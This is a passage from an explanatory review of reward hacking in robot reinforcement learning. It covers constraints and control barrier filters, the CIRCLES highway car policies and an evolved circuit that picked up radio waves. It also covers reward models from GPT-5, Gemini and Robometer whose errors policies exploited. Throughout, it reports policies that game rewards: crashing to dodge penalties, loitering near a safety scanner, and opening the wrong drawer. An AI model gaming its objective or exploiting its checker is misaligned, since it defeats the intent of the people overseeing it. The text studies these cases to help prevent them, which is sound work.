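With this change, the simulated robot learned to walk on flat ground and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A policy trained with a rival method, which adds a penalty to the training objective when the policy exceeds a limit, went over the torque limit 8 per cent of the time and earned less reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested their policies on a real Solo-12 robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time.

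The robot crossed the stairs sideways in only 42.5 per cent of attempts, because it often stayed put, which is a safe way to respect a torque limit. When the researchers also turned the speed command into a constraint, success on the sideways stairs doubled to 85 per cent, but torque violations there rose from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent.

A constraint can also be wrong for the situation. One of the limits kept the robot's body level, which helps it walk tidily on flat ground, but the robot has to tilt to climb onto a platform. Chane-Sane and colleagues switched this limit off on rough ground for their main policies. When they enforced it and the other walking-style limits everywhere, average success on the real obstacles fell to 34 per cent.

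Probabilistic termination can also weaken penalties, because it multiplies the whole current reward by a number below one when the robot exceeds a limit. Suppose a step carries a penalty of 4 points for high power use and also exceeds a torque limit, giving a termination probability of 0.5. The penalty shrinks to 2 points. With a probability of 1 it disappears, so the penalty is weakest when it is most needed. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) identified this side effect in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. They removed the problem by rewriting each penalty as a positive reward, for example for low power use.

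### Overriding the policy

Every method so far works through training, so none of them prevents the policy from breaking a limit once training is over. An override does this by checking each action before the robot carries it out. A shield is an override that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It needs a model that predicts which actions are unsafe, and at least one safe action always has to be available.

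Control barrier functions are a mathematical way to build such an override. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The filter then requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

With α at 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at the wall the robot may not approach at all. If the robot is half a metre away and its policy commands 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it, the filter makes the smallest change that meets the condition, cutting the approach speed to 0.5 and leaving the sideways speed unchanged.

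When time moves in steps, the condition requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction ρ of its value at each step. After k steps, h is at least ρᵏ times its starting value, so it can't be negative if the robot started out safe. This guarantee covers every step of every run, so it is much stronger than a limit on average cost.

A hard constraint's guarantee depends on how accurately its model describes the robot. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which the robot moves at exactly the velocity that the filter selects, but a real humanoid takes time to slow down. If it is walking at 2 metres per second when it first detects an obstacle half a metre ahead, and it needs 0.3 seconds to react, it will cover 0.6 metres in that time and hit the obstacle. The calculation also needs accurate positions, and Yang and colleagues note that noise in a real robot's estimates makes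 run-time filters hard to use.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues also show how a policy can come to depend on its override. They trained policies to move a dot to a goal in a simulated world without touching obstacles or walls. They did this with and without a filter, and with and without an extra reward for staying within the barrier condition, then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

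| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | – | 51.4% |
| Extra reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy that trained behind a filter did well until the researchers took the filter away, and then it did worse than a policy that had never had one. During training the filter had corrected its dangerous moves, so it had no reason to learn to avoid them. The extra reward supplied the reason, by charging the policy whenever the filter had to step in. (The ordinary reward had a familiar weakness. A collision cost 1 point, while a single step at full speed towards the goal earned 20.)

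Yang and colleagues then used both the filter and the extra reward to train a policy for a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran it without the filter. The robot climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on the steps and stumbled. The mathematical guarantee no longer applied once the filter was removed, but the result suggests that training with a barrier can improve a robot's behaviour. Other teams keep an override active when the machine is in service, as was done with 100 cars on a public highway.

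### A constraint covers what someone chose to measure

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) used probabilistic termination to train Bolt, a real two-legged robot with no arms and with points for feet. Their constraints show how much a designer has to think of. They include limits on knee and body collisions, turning upside down, the force on each foot, and the torque, speed and acceleration of each joint. They also limit the angles of the body, hips and knees, and how long each foot stays in the air. Exactly one foot must touch the ground during walking, and either none or both during jumping. The policy can still do something odd that stays within all of these limits.

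Constraining a quantity doesn't ensure that the robot stays within its limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues compared their simulated lunar robot with one trained without constraints. The constrained robot never broke its hard limits, but it still exceeded its softer ones, for as little as a tenth of the time that the unconstrained robot did.

Huang and colleagues ran into both problems with BRUCE. With only the energy limit and no constraint on symmetry, the robot walked unnaturally. They then added limits on foot clearance, how fast the feet hit the ground, and collisions between the robot's limbs. With all five constraints, the simulated robot fell sooner, and none of the three methods they tried met the limit on self-collision. They suspect that although the simulator measured these collisions, the training algorithm couldn't predict them well from the joint angles it received.

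The same restriction applies to shortcuts. A strict limit on the camera trick would remove it, but the hand could still learn a second shortcut that nobody had seen, just as it could after a penalty. Someone has to identify that shortcut and find a way to detect it before constraining it, unless the limit can be derived from demonstrations of good behaviour.

### The robot that slid on its hips

Sometimes a constraint prevents a shortcut that nobody had in mind. In a standard benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to travel forward as fast as it can, and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. The rule is usually there to save computing time and make learning easier. Without it, if a robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed about on the floor, the penalties for thrashing would count against the good steps that came before.

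Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed the height rule, their simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground. The training method looked for many different ways of moving and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Batra and colleagues had assumed that a value of zero was impossible for a walking robot.

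The height rule had been blocking this shortcut. An engineer who knew only the usual reasons for the rule might have removed it once computing became cheap enough, with no warning that this would allow sliding. The result shows that the reward alone did not rule out sliding. It doesn't show that ordinary training would tend to produce sliding rather than walking, because the method Batra and colleagues used is designed to find variety. The rule also has a drawback, because it would end the episode for a robot that had a good reason to crawl.

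### Collecting near misses

A termination rule written for a known shortcut can still fail to stop it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. They ran the robot's real control code in a simulator and trained a policy to test it by steering a simulated worker into collisions with the robot.

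The policy earned between 100 and 200 points for a collision, depending on the speeds involved. It also earned e^(−distance) points, always less than 1, at each step for being close to the moving robot, to guide it towards collisions. It earned nothing near a stationary robot.

The robot had an override, a laser scanner that stopped it when anything came too close, and the policy learned to use it. The simulated worker walked in front of the robot, collected reward for being near it, and triggered an emergency stop. The worker then stepped out of the scanner's range so that the robot would start again, walked back in, and repeated this until the 30-second limit. At a distance of half a metre, the worker earns about 0.6 points per step, so about 165 such steps earn as much as the least valuable collision, ignoring discounting.

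Huck and colleagues first added a termination rule, which ended the episode if the worker stayed within the scanner's range for a prolonged period without a collision. They report that this "mitigated, but not entirely avoided" the problem. One likely reason is that the rule limited how long each visit could last, while the shortcut consisted of repeated short visits.

Huck and colleagues then changed the reward to a single one at the end of the episode, equal to the highest risk reached at any point, instead of adding up the risk at every step. A hundred near misses now earned no more than the closest one, which was worth less than 1 point, while a collision was still worth at least 100. They found no reward hacking in the 27 test runs with this reward, each of which could last up to 20,000 episodes. The runs also finished sooner. In the most extreme case, the average time fell from almost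 78 hours to 35.

The termination rule made one form of the shortcut harder, while the new reward removed the incentive for it. This was possible because the fault was in the original reward, which let many small risks add up to more than a collision. Once the researchers understood this, they didn't have to list the ways a worker might loiter near a robot.

The evidence comes from one robot in one simulator, and Huck and colleagues don't claim that it holds more generally. Tests using the new reward were also incomplete. In the set-ups where the scanner was active, the policy found between five and eight of the nine kinds of collision they had defined. Training tended to return to collisions that already scored well, and a reward based only on the single worst moment adds nothing for finding a new kind.

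## How were shortcuts kept out of 100 cars on a public highway?

In November 2022, a consortium of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES sent 100 cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth morning traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system. Most of the cars were Nissans running a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team built that policy and describes the early versions that crashed in simulation to avoid penalties.

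### Why a car would leave a gap

On a crowded road, a driver who brakes slightly makes the driver behind brake a little harder, and so on down the line until someone stops. The patch of stopped cars then travels backwards through the traffic, even without an accident or obstacle ahead. This stop-and-go wave wastes fuel because every car that meets it has to brake and then speed up again. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports an experiment on a circular track in which fuel consumption rose by 63.8 per cent and traffic flow fell by 18.8 per cent when a strong wave appeared.

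A single car can weaken the wave by leaving a gap behind the car ahead. When that car brakes, the following car has room to slow gently, and the drivers behind it do not need to stop. In the circular-track experiments, one controlled car reduced the variation in speed by 49.5 to 80.8 per cent.

The reward is hard to design because the useful behaviour and the most obvious shortcut both involve leaving a gap ahead, and differ only in its size. A car that leaves 60 metres may be absorbing a traffic wave, while one that leaves 600 metres is saving fuel by holding up the traffic behind it.

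### Four rewards in simulation

The team trained its policies in a one-lane simulation. The first car replayed a drive recorded on Interstate 24. The policy drove the next car, and 24 simulated human drivers followed. Their driving model made traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (65 kilometres per hour).

The policy in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) received the speeds of its own car and the car ahead, the gap between them, the smallest and largest gaps allowed, and its own car's speed over the last half second. It also received target speeds for its current position and for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead, which a central speed planner calculated from live traffic data. Its only output was an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared.

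The team wanted to raise the miles per gallon of the traffic as a whole. That figure is known only at the end of a drive, so they used a proxy, the fuel burned at each moment. Jang and colleagues describe what happened as they revised the proxy.

| Version | Reward | Behaviour in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for acceleration | Crashed to avoid penalties; opened large gaps |
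| 2 | Added 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Still crashed and opened large gaps; most policies made fuel economy worse, and where the car itself saved fuel, the traffic did not |
| 3 | Counted the fuel of the 24 cars behind as well, over a longer period | No crashes or stopping; 20% more miles per gallon for the traffic; sat at the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Added a small penalty that grows with the gap | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

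The crashes in version 1 look like a familiar problem with penalty-only rewards, where ending an episode early avoids further penalties. The usual remedy is a bonus for every step survived, but it didn't work in version 2. Version 3 did stop the crashes, but it changed several things at once. Its longer period meant that a crash forfeited more reward, which may have mattered as much as counting the other cars' fuel.

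Another loophole was in the fuel model. An accurate model of one car has jumps where the gears change, and an optimiser can exploit them by varying the car's speed to suit that gearbox. Doing so doesn't help in traffic made up of many different cars. The team replaced the model with a smooth curve, fitted to an average car, under which a steady speed uses the least fuel.

### The reward term by term

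Lichtlé and colleagues give the weights for a reward much like version 4. At each step the policy receives

reward = −0.06 × F − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × G − 0.005 × T

F is the average rate at which the policy's car and the 24 cars behind it burn fuel. The policy's car counts for only a twenty-fifth of this average, so the policy gains little by saving fuel in its own car if it makes the drivers behind brake and speed up again.

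On its own, this term would favour stopping, because a stationary car burns the least fuel per second and, in a single lane, makes the 24 cars behind it stop too. Jang and colleagues call this the "degenerate energy-optimal solution".

The acceleration, a, is squared to penalise harsh driving much more than gentle driving. The policy loses 0.18 points when it brakes as hard as it can. The term encourages comfort and serves as a second stand-in for fuel use. A policy could avoid this penalty, too, by standing still.

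G is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. This term discourages stopping. If a car stands still 20 metres behind another that drives off at 10 metres per second, the gap reaches the 120-metre limit in ten seconds. From then on, the stationary car loses 0.6 points at every step, more than three times the penalty for the hardest braking. A car that follows too closely loses the same amount.

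T is the gap divided by the car's speed, or the number of seconds the car would take to reach the current position of the car ahead. This term discourages the car from staying just inside the largest gap allowed, as version 3 did. The penalty is small because the car needs some gap to do its job. The car loses 0.01 points for following two seconds behind and 0.03 for six seconds.

The last term applies only when the gap is over 10 metres and the speed is over 1 metre per second, which avoids dividing by a speed near zero. With a gap of 110 metres, a car moving at 1.1 metres per second loses 0.5 points per step, while at 0.9 it loses nothing under this term. In principle, a crawling car could therefore avoid the penalty by slowing to below 1 metre per second. Lichtlé and colleagues report no policy that did so, and a car that kept falling behind would soon reach the 120-metre limit.

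They found the four weights by grid search, training each candidate setting from four to eight random starting points.

### Two overrides and a charge for using them

The simulated car also had two overrides. A failsafe made it brake at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap fell below

minimum gap = 6 × (34/30 × own speed + 1 − speed of the car ahead)

The minimum gap is the distance at which the car would hit the one in front within six seconds, calculated with the car's own speed deliberately exaggerated. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the exaggerated speed is 35, the difference in speed is 5, and the minimum gap is 30 metres, or one second of travel. Without the exaggeration, the difference would be zero and the failsafe would allow the car to follow one metre behind another at motorway speed. If the car ahead slows to 20, the minimum gap rises to 90 metres.

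The gap-closing override made the car accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared when the gap grew beyond 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever was larger. At 30 metres per second, the threshold is 180 metres.

G uses these same limits, so the policy loses 0.6 points whenever an override takes over. Jang and colleagues wanted to keep the policy from learning to rely on the overrides, as the simulated dot's policy did in the previous section.

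### Fuel saved and traffic lost

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the policy in simulated traffic of 200 cars, using six recorded drives that were not in its training data. When eight of the cars (4 per cent) used the policy, the traffic's miles per gallon rose by 20 per cent on the drive with the most stop-and-go waves and by 4 per cent on a mostly free-flowing one.

These figures assume that nobody changes lane. When simulated drivers could cut into the gaps, the gain on the drive with the most waves fell to 15.4 per cent, or about 13 per cent less fuel per mile. The number of cars getting through fell by 5 per cent.

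That loss comes from the gaps. Lichtlé and colleagues found that allowing a larger maximum gap saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput. None of the four terms measures throughput. The incentive to hang back remained after all the revisions, and it was held in check by a limit of 120 metres, which Jang and colleagues describe as an arbitrary large value. A designer who cared more about throughput would have to choose a smaller limit or add a term for throughput.

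### What ran on the road

The 100-car test used a different learned policy, which adjusted each car's adaptive cruise control instead of commanding acceleration. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows down to keep a chosen distance from the car ahead. The policy chose the speed setting and one of three gap settings, equivalent to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds.

The reasons were largely practical. Most of the cars had to go back to their manufacturers unmodified, and not every model provided radar readings. But the change also removed some shortcuts. Lee and colleagues point out that a controller that commands acceleration has to ignore the car's own commands, including those from its safety systems, and needs extra safety software to replace them. A controller that only changes the cruise settings leaves the safety systems working and cannot order the car to drive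 into the one ahead.

The reward changed as well:

reward = 1 − c₁ × a² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × F − c₄ × G

Jang and colleagues don't give values for the weights. A penalty for straying from the speed planner's target replaces the time-gap penalty. G remains because the simulator could measure the gap during training. The policy could no longer measure it and could detect only whether there was a car within about 80 metres.

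The deployed controller consisted of two policies, one for speeds below 60 miles per hour and one for speeds above. The table shows why. It compares simulated traffic in which 4 per cent of cars are controlled with simulated traffic in which none are, and the ranges cover two versions of the speed planner.

| Simulated traffic | Controller | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
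| Stop-and-go wave | Deployed pair | −17.5 to −23.0% | +1.7 to +2.7% | −2.1 to −2.3% |
| Bottleneck | Deployed pair | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Free-flowing | Low-speed policy alone | −25.1 to −29.5% | +1.4 to +2.4% | −27.5 to −34.3% |
| Free-flowing | Deployed pair | 0 to +0.2% | +1.5 to +1.6% | +0.3 to +0.4% |

On a clear road with no waves to smooth, the low-speed policy saved a quarter of the fuel by making everyone drive more than a quarter slower. This looks like a shortcut, but the speed planner's targets may be part of the cause, because several hand-designed controllers that used the same planner also slowed free-flowing traffic, by 11 to 15 per cent. Jang and colleagues describe the slowdown only as difficulty in maintaining traffic speeds. Switching to the high-speed policy at 60 miles per hour removed both the slow driving and the fuel saving.

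After test drives, the team also used drivers' feedback to limit the cruise control's speed setting to between 15 miles per hour below the car's average speed over the last second and 5 above it. For a car travelling at 40, that allowed settings from 25 to 45. A second limit kept the setting between 20 and 73. The team added these limits for comfort and safety, but the minimum of 20 also blocks the project's oldest shortcut, in which a car stops on an open road to save fuel.

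### A week on Interstate 24

The policy ran on most of the fleet for three mornings. On Monday, five cars tested it while the rest used their ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday only eight test cars drove because of bad weather. More than 80 cars used the policy on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 used it on Friday, always while driving westbound.

Jang and colleagues logged the faults each day. On Monday the speed setting jumped to 59 miles per hour when a car stopped completely, and the planner sent only default values. The software that detected the direction of travel was also unreliable, because small errors in the satellite position could make a stationary car seem to be going the wrong way. On Wednesday some eastbound stretches registered as westbound, and the planner's server went down for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all, because its database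 query had become too heavy. The team fixed most of these faults overnight.

On the evidence given, none of these faults is a shortcut. They were errors in software around the policy, and there is no sign in the log that they increased the policy's reward. The log also lists no crashes, and no cars that stopped or hung back to save fuel. However, the published analysis of the road data doesn't report the size of the gap that the controlled cars kept, and the simulated policies had gone wrong most often on gap size.

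To see whether the traffic improved, the researchers used 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Traffic varies too much from day to day to simply compare mornings with and without the controlled cars, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Those close behind varied less in speed and burned less fuel on average. On Friday, the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic, measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix, was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

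The fuel result is weaker evidence of smoothing than it seems, because it measures fuel burned per second, and vehicles close behind a controlled car were also going more slowly on average. Slower cars tend to burn less fuel per second even if they use as much per mile. A policy that simply slowed everyone down could also improve this figure, for the same reason that stopping scored well in the first simulations. The variation in speed is better evidence, though traffic near the controlled cars may have differed in other ways.

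Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them. Their estimate of a 9 per cent energy saving comes from simulation. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), a tutorial on automated vehicles, is less careful and says the test reported less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers.

### An easy case for ordinary fixes

The team had several advantages that designers of other robots may lack. The policy received a short list of numbers and controlled only a car's speed along its lane. Almost any mistake it made led to a crash, an odd speed or an odd gap, all of which a simulator can measure. The team could also check the goal separately from the reward, by dividing miles by gallons for the whole line of traffic. With this check, they noticed in version 2 that a car could save its own fuel without helping anyone else. Even so, they needed several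 attempts to get a policy that drove sensibly in simulation.

Three mornings are too few to find rare faults. The fleet covered 22,752 miles during the week, some of them on ordinary cruise control. Even if the learned policy had driven every mile, a random fault that occurred on average once every 10,000 miles would have had about a 10% chance of never appearing.

Other drivers also had little time to adapt. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) puts the expected share of controlled cars at 1 to 3 per cent, on a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, so most commuters would have met few of them. If controlled cars became common, regular drivers might learn that these cars leave room to cut in. The simulated lane changes suggest that more cutting in would reduce the fuel savings, but the simulated drivers changed lanes with fixed probabilities and could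 not learn to look for gaps.

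## Does real hardware remove shortcuts found in simulation, or add new ones?

The highway-car team found its policies' shortcuts in simulation, before any policy controlled a real car. Some would have worked on the road too, because a real car can also save fuel by hanging back. Other shortcuts depend on errors in the simulator's physics, so they fail on real machines. But real machines and their surroundings also have properties that no simulator includes, and an optimiser can exploit those.

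### Physics that exists only in the simulator

A simulator calculates a robot's motion in small time steps, using simplified rules for motors, friction and contact. If these rules are wrong, the simulated robot may easily make movements that no real machine could. Such errors let the simulated walker slide along the ground with its legs hooked together, and let simulated hide-and-seek players push a ramp through a solid wall. A real robot that hooked its legs together would probably fall over, and its engineers would notice.

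Training tends to exploit such errors, because an error in the policy's favour raises its score. Dharna and colleagues describe a software-only example by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom. They then trained a policy entirely inside the predicted game to survive monsters that shoot fireballs. The policy learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting, and could even make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither effect occurs in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy visits situations unlike those the network learned from, where the network's predictions are wrong. A simulator can therefore be accurate in almost all situations but wrong in the ones the policy reaches.

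A policy can fail on hardware even if it was not exploiting the simulator. For example, a policy that learned to walk properly on a simulated floor with too much grip may slip on a real one. The usual remedies are the same whether the failure comes from an exploit or from this kind of mismatch.

### Correcting the simulator, then varying it

Engineers often start with the motors. A real motor responds late, loses some torque to friction and delivers less at high speed, whereas a crude simulated one instantly delivers whatever torque the policy commands. To model the real motor, engineers send the joint a range of commands and record its response. They replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust the delay, friction and torque limit until the simulated joint matches the recording. Then they retrain the policy.

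Recordings of a trained policy running on the real robot, like those Miller and colleagues made of Spot, are especially useful because they cover the movements the policy makes, including any it makes only because the simulator modelled them inaccurately.

Some quantities, such as floor friction and the load a robot carries, have no single correct value. Parameter randomisation, also called domain randomisation, draws new values for them in each training run, so that a policy has to do well across the whole range.

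Varying physical settings such as friction between simulated training runs can remove a shortcut that engineers haven't identified. Suppose an odd sliding gait earns 12 points when the friction coefficient is between 0.58 and 0.62 and 2 points otherwise, while proper walking always earns 10. If the simulator fixes friction at 0.6, training will favour the slide. If it draws friction evenly from 0.4 to 1.0, the slide works in only one run out of 15 and averages about 2.7 points, so training will favour walking.

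Varying a simulator's settings protects only against shortcuts that depend on those settings. If the simulator lets a ramp pass through a wall at every level of friction, varying the friction won't help.

Han and Feng (2026) point out in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that randomisation also does not guarantee safety, and that too much variation can make training unstable. They also prove that a policy which receives only the current state must lose some performance when different conditions require different actions. Suppose a long stride earns 10 points on a dry floor and 2 on a slippery one, while a short stride earns 6 on both. If the policy can't distinguish the floors and takes the long stride with probability p, it loses 4 × (1 − p) points on the dry floor and 4p on the slippery one, relative to the best stride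 for each. At least one of these losses is always 2 or more, however long the policy trains.

Han and Feng propose letting the policy infer its conditions from recent experience. A second network summarises what has happened so far, including how the machine responded to earlier actions, and the policy receives this summary along with the state. The policy acts cautiously at first and takes more risk as the summary becomes more accurate.

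### Penalties that protect the machine

A basic simulated motor doesn't overheat and its gears don't wear, so a policy can strain them without losing reward unless the reward function penalises it. Spot's reward function includes five such penalties.

If the network flips the action for one of Spot's joints between −1 and 1 at every step, the control law changes the torque by 60 × 0.2 × 2 = 24 newton-metres with each flip, fifty times a second, with the joint held still. In simulation, this may barely affect the leg's movement or the walking score, because each push cancels the last. On the real robot, the same commands would rattle the gearbox. A common penalty squares the change in the action from one step to the next, so each flip adds 4 to the penalty and a steady command adds nothing.

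Engineers often square torque penalties too, because the heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque. A motor that delivers 20 newton-metres for one second and none for the next produces about twice as much heat as one that delivers a steady 10.

A slip penalty reduces the reward based on how fast a foot moves horizontally while touching the ground. It limits wear on the foot and discourages gaits that depend on sliding friction, which simulators model only roughly. It would have made the walker's slide less rewarding, though it might also discourage a harmless shuffle on ice.

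Hardware results can still differ from simulation results. For the small humanoid BRUCE, the simulator correctly predicted that an energy constraint would save more power than a penalty, but it underestimated the difference.

### The circuit that became a radio

Training on the real machine avoids the simulator's errors, but it also removes the change of conditions that exposes many shortcuts. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the classic example, an electronic circuit.

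Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he left them out. He plugged ten transistors into a board of switches that a computer could set to connect them in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm generated designs for the connections, tested each one on the physical board, and combined and altered the best to produce the next generation. Much like reinforcement learning, the algorithm maximised a score, although it did not learn a policy.

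For a signal above 60 cycles per second, the score was

a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

where a is the strength of the signal, f its average frequency and k a constant. The ratio rewards steadiness. A signal that wandered between 20 and 25 kHz would have a ratio of 0.8 and lose a fifth of the frequency bonus. The circuit's output was sampled 20 times over two thousandths of a second.

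Below 60 cycles per second, the score was just a, without the frequency bonus. This was a patch for a known shortcut. British mains electricity hums at 50 cycles per second, so a circuit could otherwise have earned the bonus by picking up the hum.

Layzell included the term a to help the search get started. His earlier trials had rewarded only genuine oscillation, which randomly connected transistors almost never produce. He therefore rewarded any output, even noise, much as other designers reward a robot arm for reaching towards a brick.

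Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were apparently steady enough over the short sampling time for the circuits to earn a good score. The circuits used the board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial. Some of the non-oscillating circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a person's hand came near.

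The radio was a shortcut, because it earned the score without generating a signal. Several other circuits did oscillate, but only in particular surroundings:

- In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it.
- Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The circuit worked again after the computer reset the switches, with the iron on or off, but not if it set them in a different order.
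- Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

Simulation did not help explain the successful oscillators. A simulated version that included the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected in the real circuit did not oscillate.

Looking at the signal with a different instrument exposed the radio. Testing on real hardware alone had not, because the algorithm had been testing on that same hardware in the same room. Moving the board away from the computers would probably have worked too, and so might changing its surroundings throughout the search, which is the physical equivalent of parameter randomisation. Bird and Layzell similarly argue that living things evolve general solutions only where conditions vary a lot.

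The patch against mains hum addressed one signal from the surroundings but missed another. The experiment shows the risk even without a comparable case from a walking robot. However, it used an unusually sensitive circuit and placed almost no restrictions on the circuit's design, so it provides little evidence of how often a robot would find such a shortcut.

### When a camera decides what counts as success

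A more common weakness of real robots is that someone has to measure whether they succeeded. A simulator can report exactly how far a drawer has opened. In a real room, engineers increasingly give camera images and a written instruction to a learned reward model, which returns a score. If the model scores some failures highly, a policy can learn to produce those failures, as the simulated hand did with its human judges.

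These models make mistakes when scoring real robots. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, which scored recordings of real robots out of 5. It gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it was supposed to be placed on, and only a 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open. These are errors in the reward, but to show a shortcut, researchers also have to show that training made use of them.

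In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts by comparing the progress a reward model reported with the robot's actual progress. They trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, some in four simulators and some on a real robot arm, using the model's output as the only reward. When a general-purpose model, GPT-5 or Gemini, supplied the reward, the policies that failed had typically learned to get high reported progress while making little real progress. The analysis combines simulated and real tasks, so it doesn't establish how often this happened on the real arm.

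Schroeder and colleagues' fix was to train a new reward model, SOLE-R1, on bad attempts as well as good ones. They made bad attempts in simulation by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations. For videos of real robots, they played short sections backwards, so an object appeared to move away from its goal. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for policies trained with GPT-5 and 5 for those trained with Gemini. A version of SOLE-R1 trained almost entirely on expert videos gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, and policies exploited it much more.

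SOLE-R1's failures were more often safer ones, where the reward model correctly rated the attempt as unsuccessful but its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues still warn that policies can exploit its errors in unfamiliar conditions, and say that physical robots need external constraints and monitoring.

A narrower version of the same fix is to collect near misses for one task. *PAKT* (2026) describes a success detector for assembly tasks, trained on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. The failures deliberately include partly inserted parts, crooked parts and, for a memory module, contact with the wrong slot. These examples make false successes less likely, but someone has to think of each kind of near miss and photograph it.

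Engineers can also check the robot's joint sensors for signs that a reported success was false. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested this in simulation on two tasks. The joint readings helped separate true from false successes through differences in speed of about one part in a thousand. A real robot's sensors would not pick up differences that small, so this fix depended on the simulator.

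### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Improving a reward model on one test does not make it safe to optimise against. *Robometer* (2026) compared a new reward model, also called Robometer, with an earlier one, RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object. During training, RoboReward correctly detected 6 successes and reported 45 false ones, while Robometer detected 18 and reported no false ones. These counts are evidence about the reward models, not about hardware.

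Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, then found that policies could exploit the same kind of mistake in Robometer. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer received eight images from each attempt and estimated the probability of success. Training raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer further open also rose, by 11 points.

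Neither of the usual checks on a reward model revealed this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. That figure was high because the robot achieved very little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise. When the robot had failed by opening the upper drawer, the figure fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance.

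A wrong drawer can become more common even though it scores slightly less than the right one. If training maximises reward while penalising the policy for moving too far from where it started, the best policy follows

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows a larger change. The table applies this to the simulated drawer task, as if every attempt of a given kind received the average score for that kind. The value of β, 0.5, is chosen to give a change of about the right size.

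| Outcome | Average score | Before training | Formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Only the upper drawer opened further | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

Both kinds of opened drawer score well above the overall average of 0.32, so both become more common and the other failures become rarer.

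Luo and colleagues next ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. They also tested policies trained on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each row of the table covers 120 attempts.

| Reward during simulated training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
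| True drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

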